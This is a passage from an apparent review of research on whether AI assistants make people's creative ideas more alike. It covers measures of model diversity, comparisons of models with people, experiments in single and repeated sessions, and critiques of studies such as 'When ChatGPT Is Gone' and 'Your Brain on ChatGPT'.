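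Answers to the same prompt also look alike because they share a subject and format. In the same study, the typical cosine similarity was about 0.11 for pairs of answers to different prompts and 0.70 to 0.72 for pairs that gave different ideas in answer to the same prompt. Jiang and colleagues, whose 2025 paper coined the term "Artificial Hivemind", had treated 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 20 to 32% of the pairs with different ideas exceeded it. Jiang and colleagues' own pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so a shared prompt explains much but not all of the similarity they found.

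### Comparing a model with people

Azad and Baten built their method around the human comparison. They use "crowding" to mean the average similarity between two independent answers to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculate it separately for people and for the model:

excess-crowding coefficient = model crowding − human crowding (or 0, if the result is negative)

human-relative diversity ratio = (1 − model crowding) ÷ (1 − human crowding)

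Suppose human crowding is 0.60 and model crowding is 0.70. The excess-crowding coefficient is 0.10, and the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75, which means the model's answers are three-quarters as spread out as people's. At a ratio of 1 or more, the model adds no crowding beyond what people produce unaided.

In the main version, similarity is (1 + cosine similarity) ÷ 2, so two unrelated texts score 0.5 instead of 0. This halves the excess-crowding coefficient compared with plain cosine similarity but leaves the ratio unchanged.

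Azad and Baten used three tasks:

- Stories: 87 very short stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to three prompts.
- Alternative uses: 3,047 ideas from 109 people for a shoe, a button, a key, a pencil and a car tire.
- Slogans: 659 slogans for a new smartphone, which 95 people wrote in three minutes each.

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered every prompt 50 times, giving one idea each time. For tasks where people gave several ideas, Azad and Baten sampled one per person so that people with many ideas would not be overrepresented.

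They then tried two ways of making the models' output more varied. One was to tell the model to write as a person with a given personality, using 32 combinations of five traits. The other was to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are.

| Task | Model | Ratio, neutral prompt | Ratio, mixed personalities | Change in ratio from lowest to highest temperature |
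|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | GPT-5.4 | 0.37 | 0.62 | +0.05 |
| Stories | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.45 | 0.72 | +0.02 |
| Alternative uses | GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.51 | +0.01 |
| Alternative uses | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.74 | +0.14 |
| Alternative uses | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.77 | +0.15 |
| Slogans | GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 0.93 | +0.16 |
| Slogans | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.96 | +0.25 |
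| Slogans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.93 | +0.14 |

With a neutral prompt, every ratio was well below 1. The lowest was for GPT-5.4's slogans, where crowding was about 0.93 for the model and 0.60 for people. Mixing personalities raised eight of the nine ratios, and the fall in the ninth was small enough to be due to chance. The temperature results are weaker evidence because they cover three temperatures per model, with only ten answers per prompt at each.

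The size of the gap also depends on what counts as similar. When Azad and Baten compared one-sentence plot summaries instead of full stories, the ratios rose to between 0.51 and 0.59. When they sorted the alternative uses into concepts and counted only matching concepts as similar, the ratios rose to between 0.72 and 0.94. Even at these higher ratios, the model can repeat itself much more often than people repeat each other. If two people named the same use 5% of the time, a ratio of 0.87 would mean that the model repeated itself about 17% of the time.

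The last part of the method estimates what crowding costs a user who wants to stand out when X other people use the same model for the same task:

share of the value of distinctiveness lost = 1 − e^(−X × excess-crowding coefficient)

With a coefficient of 0.10 and ten other users, the loss is 63%. For the nine combinations in the table, the loss with ten other users would be between 73 and 96%. These figures are probably too high, because the formula uses the coefficient as the chance that another user's idea makes a given user's idea redundant. The coefficient is a difference in average similarity, and two slogans can be somewhat more alike than usual without either being redundant.

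### Switching to another model

If each model repeated itself but differed from the others, people could restore variety by using different assistants. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested whether models differ from one another as much as people do, using 22 models and 102 people. Their main comparison used seven models from different developers, so that similarities within a model family would not explain the result. On the alternative-uses task, the models' individual answers were about as original as people's. But two models' lists of uses were more alike than two people's, with an average cosine distance of 0.459 compared with 0.738. They found the same pattern when they asked for chains of associated words (0.534 compared with 0.835) and for ten unrelated nouns (0.665 compared with 0.819).

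Part of the gap between models and people came from the form of their answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the gap shrank by about half, with distances of 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. Telling the models to be bold and original, and promising them $200 for the highest score, raised the distance between their full lists from 0.459 to 0.576. Telling them to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett also tried higher temperatures, which made the answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish. A second assistant is therefore likely to add less variety than a second person would.

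### Are models becoming more alike?

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 the alternative-uses task and 100 open-ended requests from real users. They compared models from different companies released at about the same time. On alternative uses, the average distance between models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest releases to below 0.40 among the latest. On the real requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The distance fell in all 1,000 random selections of one model per company in each period. Patel and colleagues treated each model's whole list of uses as a single text and did not control for length. If newer models write longer lists, that alone could make them look more alike.

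Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, studied facts instead of creative ideas. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and K-pop, using 200 differently worded prompts per topic. Another model broke the answers into 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing. The researchers then calculated the effective number of claims with the formula used for the effective number of ideas. Comparing equal numbers of claims would have understated the variety of the more varied sources, so they adjusted the samples so that each captured about the same estimated share of all the claims its source would produce.

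The most varied model, GPT-5, had an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, about 16% below the 3,110 for the top 40 Google results. University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release about the study, describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but 18.7% is how much more varied search was than GPT-5. The comparison doesn't describe one person's reading, since few people read 40 pages about a topic or ask about it in 200 ways.

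Wright and colleagues found, though, that the variety of claims had risen over time in every model family except Qwen, with especially large gains for GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Models made more varied claims when they consulted web pages before answering than when they did not, and small models made more varied claims than large ones.

This rise is compatible with the convergence Patel and colleagues found, because Wright and colleagues measured the range of each model, while Patel and colleagues measured the distance between models. For example, one model might make claims A and B in 2023 while another makes C and D, and by 2026 both might make all of A to F. Each model's range would have tripled, but the two models would now make the same claims, having shared none in 2023. The studies also covered different tasks and periods, and Wright and colleagues included no models from after 2025.

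The convergence between models is less certain than the gap between models and people. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* covers five model families, with one release from each in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The embedding distance between families fell by 10%, in line with Patel and colleagues. But when the researchers matched answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6%. This measure agreed better with people's judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing (a correlation of 0.61, against 0.42 for embeddings of whole answers). The researchers also found that newer models repeated themselves more when given exactly the same prompt again. A model can repeat itself more in this way and still produce a wider range of claims when the wording changes, as happened in Wright and colleagues' test.

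### From the model's answers to the user's ideas

An assistant's effect on exploration depends on what the user asks, sees, accepts, revises and looks for elsewhere, and on how the next session starts. Tests of the model alone replace the user's questions with fixed prompts and sample the replies a user might see. They do not measure the later steps. Nguyen and colleagues criticize earlier work on model diversity for this reason.

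Real users rarely send identical prompts. The story writer might mention her cannery, her favorite authors and the draft she abandoned last week. The gains from mixed personalities suggest that such differences could remove much of the crowding between users, though not necessarily by adding ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, telling models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one embedding measure of variety, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. None of these tests shows how one person's questions change over months of use.

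Users see more variety when the assistant offers several ideas instead of one. Of the 750 time metaphors, 132 were lists of alternatives, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in those lists. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23 with the lists and 1.86 without them. Azad and Baten asked for exactly one idea per request, so their ratios may understate the variety available to someone who asks for ten.

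Users can also choose the least obvious suggestion on a list, or take the first every time. If the story writer rejects every plot she has seen before, the model's rare answers matter more to her than how similar its answers are on average. These habits may change with experience. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports that people who had used AI more tended to rely more heavily on its suggestions, and that their work was more alike. The comparison is between different people, so it doesn't show that experience caused the reliance.

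Users can change a suggestion a great deal before it becomes finished work. In one study from the same research, participants spent up to 50% more time on their prompts without a matching gain in diversity. In a second study, participants put little extra effort into prompting but produced much more varied work, apparently because of their own edits. Some writers also move away from an assistant's early suggestions, which would make the finished stories more varied than the suggestions.

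Whether the assistant replaces other sources or adds to them matters as much. Someone who stops searching the web and asks GPT-5 instead will probably meet fewer distinct claims, while someone who does both will meet at least as many as before. Wright and colleagues compared the two sources but did not study how people divide their time between them. No test of a model can show whether the story writer still talks to friends about her plots.

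Tests of the model alone start every conversation with no history, whereas a user starts each session with the ideas and habits she took from the last one. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) notes that even the experiments on how actively people take part used short, single sessions, and it treats the effect of sustained engagement as a separate question.

A model with very little variety could still widen one person's exploration over many sessions. Suppose a model can produce only ten plots and gives each user one at random every month. If the story writer had been rotating among three plots of her own and now used the model's instead, she would write six or seven different plots in ten months, on average, though thousands of other users would be writing the same ten. A model with thousands of plots would score far better on every test in this section, but it would narrow her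 exploration if she liked the first plot so much that she spent all ten months asking for variations on it.

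## Single-session experiments

To find out what people do with a model's answers, researchers randomly assign participants to do a creative task with an assistant or alone, usually in one sitting. They then compare how similar people's work is within each group. Random assignment means that a difference between the groups cannot come from curious people being quicker to adopt an assistant.

### The average effect

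*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer, statistically averages 61 results from 19 studies. According to Dolan's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026), de Rooij and Biskjaer searched for work published between 2022 and early 2026 and included only studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone. This excludes experiments that only compare one kind of assistant with another.

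The studies contributed about three results each, and results from the same study tend to resemble one another. In a simple average, a study that measured similarity in six ways would count six times. De Rooij and Biskjaer therefore used a three-level model, which separates the variation among results within a study from the variation between studies.

On average, people who used AI produced work that was more alike. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same 19 studies, reports a difference of 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted piece has about a 59% chance of resembling other people's work more than a randomly chosen unassisted piece does. With no effect, the chance would be 50%. The difference remained when de Rooij and Biskjaer varied their analysis, and publication bias did not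 explain it.

A year earlier, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, estimated a much larger loss of diversity, 0.86 standard deviations, and a gain of 0.27 in the creativity of people's work. The two averages differ so much that the effect probably varies widely between studies, and neither is a good forecast for a particular task.

De Rooij and Biskjaer traced some of the variation to the type of task. The effect was strongest when people solved a defined problem, such as improving public transportation, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. They found no strong evidence that the effect differed among open-ended exercises, writing and visual art.

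### Better work that is more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story on a randomly assigned topic. About a third worked alone, a third could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning whether the writers had used AI.

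The raters judged stories to be 5.4% more novel when the writer could request one idea and 8.1% more novel when the writer could request five. The gains went mainly to people who had scored poorly on a short creativity test, in which they named ten words as different from one another as possible. High scorers' stories were rated highly with or without AI.

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale of 0 to 100, stories written with one AI idea scored 0.87 points higher than unassisted stories, and those written with up to five scored 0.72 points higher. These increases are small, but they equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of the unassisted stories' scores, which was only 8.1 points. The assisted stories were also about 5% closer to the AI's ideas than unassisted stories were to AI ideas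 on the same topic, as one would expect if the ideas had anchored the writers.

Writers who could request up to five ideas requested 2.55 on average. Some may have considered more plots than they would have thought of alone, but the experiment recorded only each person's finished story.

Convergence can be much stronger. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalyzed the experiments in which Lee and Chung had people brainstorm with ChatGPT, with web search or without help. In the main results of those six experiments, ideas developed with ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, were rated 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations higher for creativity. *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT"* (Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had reproduced these results from the original data.

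The Wharton researchers examined how much participants' ideas overlapped. In one task, participants invented a toy using a brick and a fan. *New in Nature*, an announcement from the researchers' own Mack Institute, reports that 94% of the ChatGPT users' ideas shared concepts with others, and that nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, reports that all the ideas from people working alone were unique. Across the experiments, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons with other methods.

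The toy task is an extreme case. It gave everyone the same two objects. The researchers note that participants often typed similar requests, so the users probably contributed to the convergence along with the model. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that people who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most unique concepts, so looking for help doesn't necessarily make people's ideas alike.

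### Who does which part of the work

Participants in an experiment often have little reason to improve on an assistant's first suggestion. The two trials in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* gave them a reason by offering half the participants bonuses for originality and the other half bonuses for technical quality. In the first trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the second, 400 people wrote sales pitches for a digital camera. In each trial, half the participants could converse freely with GPT-5 mini while they wrote.

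Most people who had the assistant asked it for at least one complete draft (91% in the story trial and 83% in the pitch trial). Many of the drafted stories began with "I woke up in". On embedding measures, the assistant's first drafts were on average 43% more alike than the texts people submitted, so people restored much of the lost diversity before submitting. In the story trial they recovered nearly all the variety in wording, but their narratives and styles remained more alike than those of people writing alone. Across both trials, AI-assisted work was significantly more alike than unassisted work in 19 of 28 embedding tests.

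Bonuses for originality made the assisted pitches more varied on six of seven embedding measures, though still less varied than unassisted pitches. The stories mostly shifted in the same direction, but the shifts were small enough that they could be due to chance. People offered originality bonuses also copied less. In their median pitch, 67% of three-word sequences came from the assistant, compared with 87% when the bonus was for quality.

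Story writers who kept little of the assistant's text produced work about as varied as that of people without an assistant. But the writers chose how much to keep, and those who kept little may have started with more distinctive ideas. All the story writers had up to five minutes to plan before they could use the assistant, so the trial is mainly evidence about writing up an idea rather than finding one.

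Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested the stages of story writing separately. One contributor planned the story, another wrote a draft, and others reviewed and revised it twice. Each contributor was either a different person or a separate run of GPT-4 Turbo. The study included 333 people and 427 versions of stories. Diversity, measured as the average embedding distance between final stories on the same prompt, was 0.53 when people did every stage and 0.19 when AI did.

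Giving people a single role in an otherwise automated chain recovered part of the difference:

| Role done by people | Diversity of final stories |
|---|---|
| Revising | 0.401 |
| Planning | 0.358 |
| Writing the draft | 0.278 |
| Reviewing | 0.214 |

The comparison favored revising, because people revised each story twice and no AI changed the text afterwards. Revising may also have made the stories less creative, since they had the lowest average creativity rating of the four groups. Human reviewers added so little diversity that their stories were statistically indistinguishable from fully automated ones.

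Stories that began with a human plan and stories that began with a human draft were about equally varied at first, but the AI's revisions removed about twice as much diversity from those that began with a draft. If the same holds in work with an assistant, the story writer would keep more of her distinctiveness by bringing her own plot than by asking for a plot and commenting on the result. This is a guess, because each person in the experiment did only one job and had no conversation with the AI.

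The form of the conversation matters too. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people to find new uses for car equipment such as cameras and speakers. Some worked alone. The others used GPT-4.1 in one of four ways:

- Questions: the model offered facts and an analogy from another field, and later asked questions to help the person develop a chosen idea.
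- Suggestions: the model offered three alternative ideas, then three ways to develop one.
- Rewriting: the person typed an idea of up to ten words, and the model turned it into a full proposal that the person could edit.
- Ordinary chat: the person used the model without any special instructions.

In the first three groups, people wrote down an idea before the model contributed. Maier and colleagues could therefore compare each person's first idea with their refined one:

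| Assistance | Rated quality | Diversity of final ideas | Change from first to refined idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | +0.07 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | −0.03 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | −0.09 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | – |
| None | 2.68 | 0.343 | – |

One person in the questions group first proposed using car cameras for video calls. After a model response about the cameras' ability to see in infrared, the person proposed using them to detect threats. In the rewriting group, 18 of 20 people sampled accepted the model's version without developing it further.

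The last column shows whether a person's idea moved away from or toward the average first idea in their group, not whether that person explored more broadly. If everyone had moved from video calls to threat detection, all their scores could have risen even though they ended with the same idea. This did not happen in the questions group, where the final ideas were diverse. But ordinary chat, without the structured questions, produced equally varied ideas, and more varied ones than no assistance. Maier and colleagues suggest that some of the variety from ordinary chat came from ideas that did not strictly follow the task's rules.

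In a repeat of the experiment, 640 people invented products for university students. As in the first experiment, rewriting in one step produced less varied ideas than questions did. This time, suggestions clearly preserved more diversity than rewriting, and ordinary chat produced more varied ideas than questions. When the model offered rewrites in several steps and the person chose among them, the ideas were about as varied as with questions. The ranking of the methods other than one-step rewriting and questions seems to depend on the task.

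### How much room the task leaves

An experiment with programmers also found that the effect depended on the task. Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, had 20 programmers solve two problems with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant running GPT-4.1, and two without outside help. Each pair included one problem that required an algorithm to meet a strict time or memory limit and one open-ended design task, such as building a calendar application.

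Solutions to the same algorithm problem were 44.9% closer together on average with Copilot. Only two of the four algorithm problems had enough solutions in both conditions to compare, and the distance fell for both of those problems. Saghi and colleagues found no reliable difference for the design tasks.

Some of this convergence may be welcome, since a problem with a strict speed limit may have only a few good answers. With Copilot, 32 of 40 solutions were fully correct, compared with 18 of 40 without it. Saghi and colleagues left incorrect solutions out of the similarity comparison, so errors alone cannot account for the greater variety of the unassisted work. Some of that variety might come from differences in form. Only 19 of the 40 unassisted solutions were programs that ran, and the rest included unfinished code and plain-language descriptions. Nearly all the assisted solutions were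 working programs, which could make them score as more similar even with an embedding model designed to handle both forms.

One of Lee and Chung's experiments showed no clear drop in diversity. The Wharton researchers suggest that the task was so narrow that people's answers may have had little diversity to lose.

The programming experiment also recorded how people reached their solutions, which studies of finished work cannot show. Without Copilot, people generated ideas more often and for longer, and had more moments of sudden insight. Seven of them considered several algorithms before choosing one. With Copilot, four people pasted in the whole problem. One participant described the temptation: "I could just stop thinking at any moment".

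Less time spent generating ideas suggests less exploration within the session, but it could also mean that people found a good approach sooner. Saghi and colleagues did not report how many approaches each person considered. They counted distinct ideas across everyone's solutions. The algorithm problems had 9 without Copilot and 6 with it, and the design tasks had 11 without it and 13 with it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

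### When AI ideas make a group more varied

The experiments so far mostly compare AI users with people who work alone. Outside the laboratory, people also get ideas from one another, which can make their ideas converge even without AI. In Li and colleagues' all-human chains, diversity fell by 0.11 between the first draft and the final revision.

Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the effects of seeing AI ideas and other people's ideas. They collected 3,414 ideas from 844 volunteers, who suggested creative uses for a tire, a shoe, a table, a bottle or a pair of pants. Before answering, each person ranked a set of examples. In the comparison group, the examples were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants, so the next few people saw each new idea. Each chain of participants ended after 20 people, and a new one began. In other groups, ideas from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, replaced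 a few or many of the human examples.

In the human-only chains, ideas became more alike as the chain went on. With many AI examples, this did not happen, and the group's ideas were more varied overall. A few AI examples made little or no difference. Creativity scores were about the same in every group.

The likely explanation is that people in the human-only chains kept building on the same few ideas, while ChatGPT's examples came from outside the chain and interrupted the convergence. This result is compatible with Doshi and Hauser's, because the alternative to an AI idea was the writer's own idea in their experiment, but an idea that the previous few people had already seen in Ashkinaze and colleagues'. Ashkinaze and colleagues' volunteers also could not ask ChatGPT for more examples or have it write their answer, so they had to come up with their own.

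For the story writer, the effect on collective diversity may therefore depend on where she would otherwise get her plots. If she and her friends have been reusing one another's plots for years, an assistant could make the group's plots more varied, at least at first. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that small differences in the rate of change could add up over time. But a chain of 20 people who each spend a couple of minutes on an idea is poor evidence of how one person changes over 20 uses of an assistant.

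### One idea from each person

None of these experiments measured individual breadth. Most could not have, because each person produced only one story, toy or pitch. Volunteers in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment gave up to five ideas, but each idea was for a different object and under a different condition. Maier and colleagues compared two versions of the same person's idea, which shows how the idea changed but not how many directions the person explored. De Rooij and Biskjaer's average also concerns similarity between people, so it estimates only homogenization.

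Researchers could partly fix this by asking each participant for ten ideas and measuring the variety within each list. They would still need a record of each person's earlier work to calculate the new-idea rate.

A single session also cannot show habituation, the weakening of a response with repeated exposure. The forged-painting plot might impress the story writer in January but bore her by June, when she might start pushing the assistant for stranger suggestions. Or by then she might have stopped looking past its first suggestion. In the incentives trials, people's stories became less alike over about twenty minutes of editing, but we can't infer from this how much editing they would do in their hundredth session.

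People also learn from using an assistant. The story writer might discover which requests lead to unusual plots, or she might fall out of practice at inventing her own. De Rooij and Biskjaer found preliminary signs in a small group of studies that people's ideas remain more alike in later tasks done without AI.

The most serious limitation for studying exploration is that the experimenter chooses the task. Doshi and Hauser assigned topics at random, and Lee and Chung's participants had to use the brick and the fan. This makes people's work comparable, but it removes their decision about what to work on. If an assistant made courtroom dramas easier to write than other stories, the story writer might write nothing else for a year. An experiment that gave every writer the same topic for twenty minutes would not detect this.

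## Experiments that follow people over several sessions

Experiments with several sessions can show whether an assistant's effect grows or fades with use. They can also reveal a carry-over effect, a difference that remains when someone who has used the assistant works without it. To detect one, researchers use an assistant-free probe, a task that people do alone at intervals. For example, a writer who uses an assistant to plot stories could plot one a month without it. Most experiments that have tested for carry-over in creative work have lasted minutes or days.

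### A week with ChatGPT and a month after it

The best-known experiment is *When ChatGPT Is Gone*, a laboratory study of 61 college students. The blogger birolbaskan recounts in *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?* that it went viral. All the students worked alone on day 1 as a baseline. On days 2 to 6, about half used ChatGPT, while the control group kept working alone. Nobody had ChatGPT on day 7 or in a follow-up on day 30. On each day of the first week, students did an alternative-uses task and a harder task, such as devising new features for a company's product. The follow-up had only an alternative-uses task.

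On all five days that the students had ChatGPT, their product ideas scored higher than the control group's for quality, public appeal and likely market success. On day 7, the groups' scores were too close to tell apart. The researchers conclude that creative performance was also back at its baseline on day 30, though the paper's text and tables give conflicting results for novelty on that day.

The students' answers also became more alike, as in the pooled single-session studies that Dolan reports. The table shows the average embedding similarity between the answers of students in the same group.

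| Day | ChatGPT available to its group | Alternative uses, control | Alternative uses, ChatGPT group | Product ideas, control | Product ideas, ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
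| 7 | No | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 30 | No | 0.33 | 0.39 | – | – |

For alternative uses, the gap between the groups averaged 0.13 while one group had ChatGPT. It shrank to 0.03 on day 7 and was 0.06 on day 30. The researchers conclude that the effect "remains pronounced even after one month".

These scores compare students with one another, so they can rise while each student's own range of ideas stays the same. That may have happened here, because flexibility (the number of kinds of use in a student's list) was nearly equal in the two groups on day 7, at 5.80 and 5.71. The groups continued to differ in how similar students' ideas were to one another, but the experiment did not show that any student's own ideas had narrowed.

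However, flexibility on day 7 describes only one list. A student could name six kinds of use every day but repeat the same six all week. Comparing each student's later ideas with their earlier ones could help show whether this happened, since the students produced 3,302 ideas for the alternative-uses tasks, or about 54 each.

### How strong the evidence of persistence is

A group of 31 students makes 465 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. One student who thinks of unusual uses lowers the similarity of 30 pairs. A test that ignores this will make a chance difference look far more certain than it is. A better test would randomly reassign students, not pairs, to the two groups many times and count how often a gap of at least 0.06 appeared.

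The day-30 gap also comes from a single task, and similarity varied widely between tasks. The control group's score rose from 0.30 on day 4 to 0.48 on day 5, an increase three times the size of the day-30 gap, without any change in how those students worked. The comparison is fair because both groups did the same task on a given day, but another object might have produced a larger gap or none.

The study's other measures are mixed. The researchers compressed the embeddings into two-dimensional maps and drew an ellipse around each group's answers. For alternative uses, both ellipses had an area of 0.22 on day 7, but on day 30 the areas were 0.15 for the ChatGPT group and 0.23 for the control group. For product ideas, the ChatGPT group's answers had a larger standard deviation on the map than the control group's on every day, including the five days with ChatGPT. The paper nevertheless describes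 a narrower spread that continued through days 7 and 30. Compressing embeddings this way distorts distances, so the maps are weaker evidence than the similarity scores.

The researchers also counted the strings of characters that two students' answers had in common. On day 30 the average was 2.34 in the ChatGPT group and 1.45 in the control group. Longer answers share more strings by chance, so this count has the same weakness that Liu and Shu found in embeddings. The paper also reports its day-1 figures inconsistently. The text gives 0.36 and 0.35 as the rates of shared strings, but the table lists those figures as embedding similarities and gives 3.44 and 3.51 for shared strings.

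If the likeness did persist, the ChatGPT users may have remembered the same kinds of suggestion and reused them. Another possible cause is that the control group had spent five more days practicing without help, which may have taught those students to look for less obvious answers. The researchers describe the later answers as "AI-like", but similarity between students' answers doesn't show that they resemble ChatGPT's.

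According to birolbaskan, the study spread with the claim that anyone who had used ChatGPT for writing or brainstorming in the previous six months might have suffered permanent creative damage. As birolbaskan notes, the study does not seem to show that. The students used ChatGPT for five days, and the researchers last tested them about a month after the experiment began. Their creative performance fell back to the control group's level, not below it. The title of the later journal version, *Creative scar without generative AI*, fits the viral claim better than it fits these results.

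### Ready-made ideas and coaching

Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, fitted a similar sequence of assisted and unassisted work into about 12 minutes. In the first of two experiments, 460 people listed unusual uses for three objects, such as a tire or a bottle, with two minutes for each. They worked in one of three ways:

- Alone.
- With ready-made ideas: GPT-4o generated uses for the object, and each person saw seven of them.
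- With coaching: GPT-4o offered seven strategies based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist, without naming any uses.

Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute as a distraction and listed uses for a fourth object alone.

In this last round, people who had received coaching gave ideas that were less original than those of people who had always worked alone. The ideas within each coached person's list were also more similar to one another, as they had been during the assisted rounds. People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ reliably from the control group on either measure. The similarity result concerns variety within a person, unlike most of the evidence from single sessions, but it covers only a two-minute list.

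Ready-made ideas may have had little lasting effect because people made little use of them. GPT-4o's suggestions scored nearly half a point higher for originality, on a five-point scale, than the ideas people submitted after seeing them. People also submitted almost two fewer uses per object than the seven suggested to them, so many seem to have preferred their own ideas to more original ones they could have copied. Someone who asks an assistant for story plots because she has none may behave differently.

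Kumar and colleagues also checked whether people returned to their own earlier ideas. They compared each idea from the last round with everything the same person had written in the first three rounds and recorded the highest similarity. Coached people tended to stay closer to their earlier ideas than people who had worked alone, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). This measure is close to a new-idea rate, but each person's history covered only six minutes.

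Kumar and colleagues conclude that coaching also made different people's ideas more alike after it ended. This is less convincing than the result for individual lists. The three groups were about equally diverse during the assisted rounds, so the convergence would have had to begin after the coaching stopped. The researchers estimated group diversity by drawing seven ideas at random, 150 times for each phase and condition. Repeating the draw makes the average more precise but doesn't increase the number of people studied.

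The second experiment used puzzles with one right answer. For example, people had to find the word that goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm", which is "book". The 640 participants tried three puzzles, with help unless they were in the control group, and then two more alone. On those two, people who had received hints from GPT-4o scored 10.6 percentage points lower than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 18.6 points. People who had received the answers did not differ reliably from the control group. The puzzles do not measure breadth, but the results suggest that the harm from coaching was not limited to one task.

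These results seem to conflict with Maier and colleagues' finding that a model's questions led to more varied ideas than one-step rewriting did. But Maier and colleagues' model asked about the particular idea a person had chosen, while Kumar and colleagues' participants could apply the same strategies to object after object. The form of help may therefore matter more than whether it counts as coaching. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the coaching took more effort to read and apply, so tiredness could also explain the poorer results afterwards. Unlike users of a real assistant, their participants could not reply to the model.

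### Essays over four months

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) followed people for much longer, with four sessions over four months. Fifty-four participants wrote essays in the first three sessions, in fixed groups of 18 that used ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Eighteen of them came back for the fourth session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and people who had worked without tools used ChatGPT. The essays are the study's only evidence about the range of people's ideas, although it became famous for its recordings of brain activity.

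Kosmyna and colleagues compared the names, recurring phrases and topics in the essays and found that essays from the same group resembled one another. Their summary reports this similarity for the groups generally, so it does not by itself show that ChatGPT users converged more than people who wrote alone. Essays that answer the same question under the same conditions will have some similarities whatever tools the writers use.

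The essay results are also based on very little data. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, note that some figures for individual topics rest on only two to four essays per group. They estimate that the design needed about 159 participants. One figure shows results for a group that switched from no tools to a search engine, though the study had no such group. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* also reports scientists' warnings against reading too much into such a small experiment.

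In the fourth session, the former ChatGPT users wrote without the assistant, but the session repeated essay questions from earlier ones. Stanković and colleagues argue that familiarity or practice could therefore account for some of the changes, and they suggest adding people who answer a familiar question with the same tool as before. The repetition is an even bigger problem for measuring exploration, because it sent writers back to subjects they had already covered and gave them no chance to choose a new one.

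Stanković and colleagues also note that participants complained that they had too little time, which may have made them rely on ChatGPT more than they otherwise would. The story writer has no such deadline when she plans a story at home.

### Repeated use without a probe

Other studies have people work with an assistant repeatedly but don't test them alone afterwards. These studies can show how people's use of the assistant changes, but not whether people carry anything over to work without it.

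In a study by Luan, Kim and Zhou that Rice Business describes, people proposed solutions to social and environmental problems, such as climate change, over ten consecutive rounds. Some worked alone and others worked with generative AI. Repetition alone did not make the people with AI more creative. Most used it as "little more than an idea machine", either proposing a concept and waiting for a response or asking for more ideas. Over the rounds, they devoted less of their conversation with the AI to exchanging feedback and refining ideas. If the story writer's habits changed in the same way, she might see more plots in June than in January but develop fewer.

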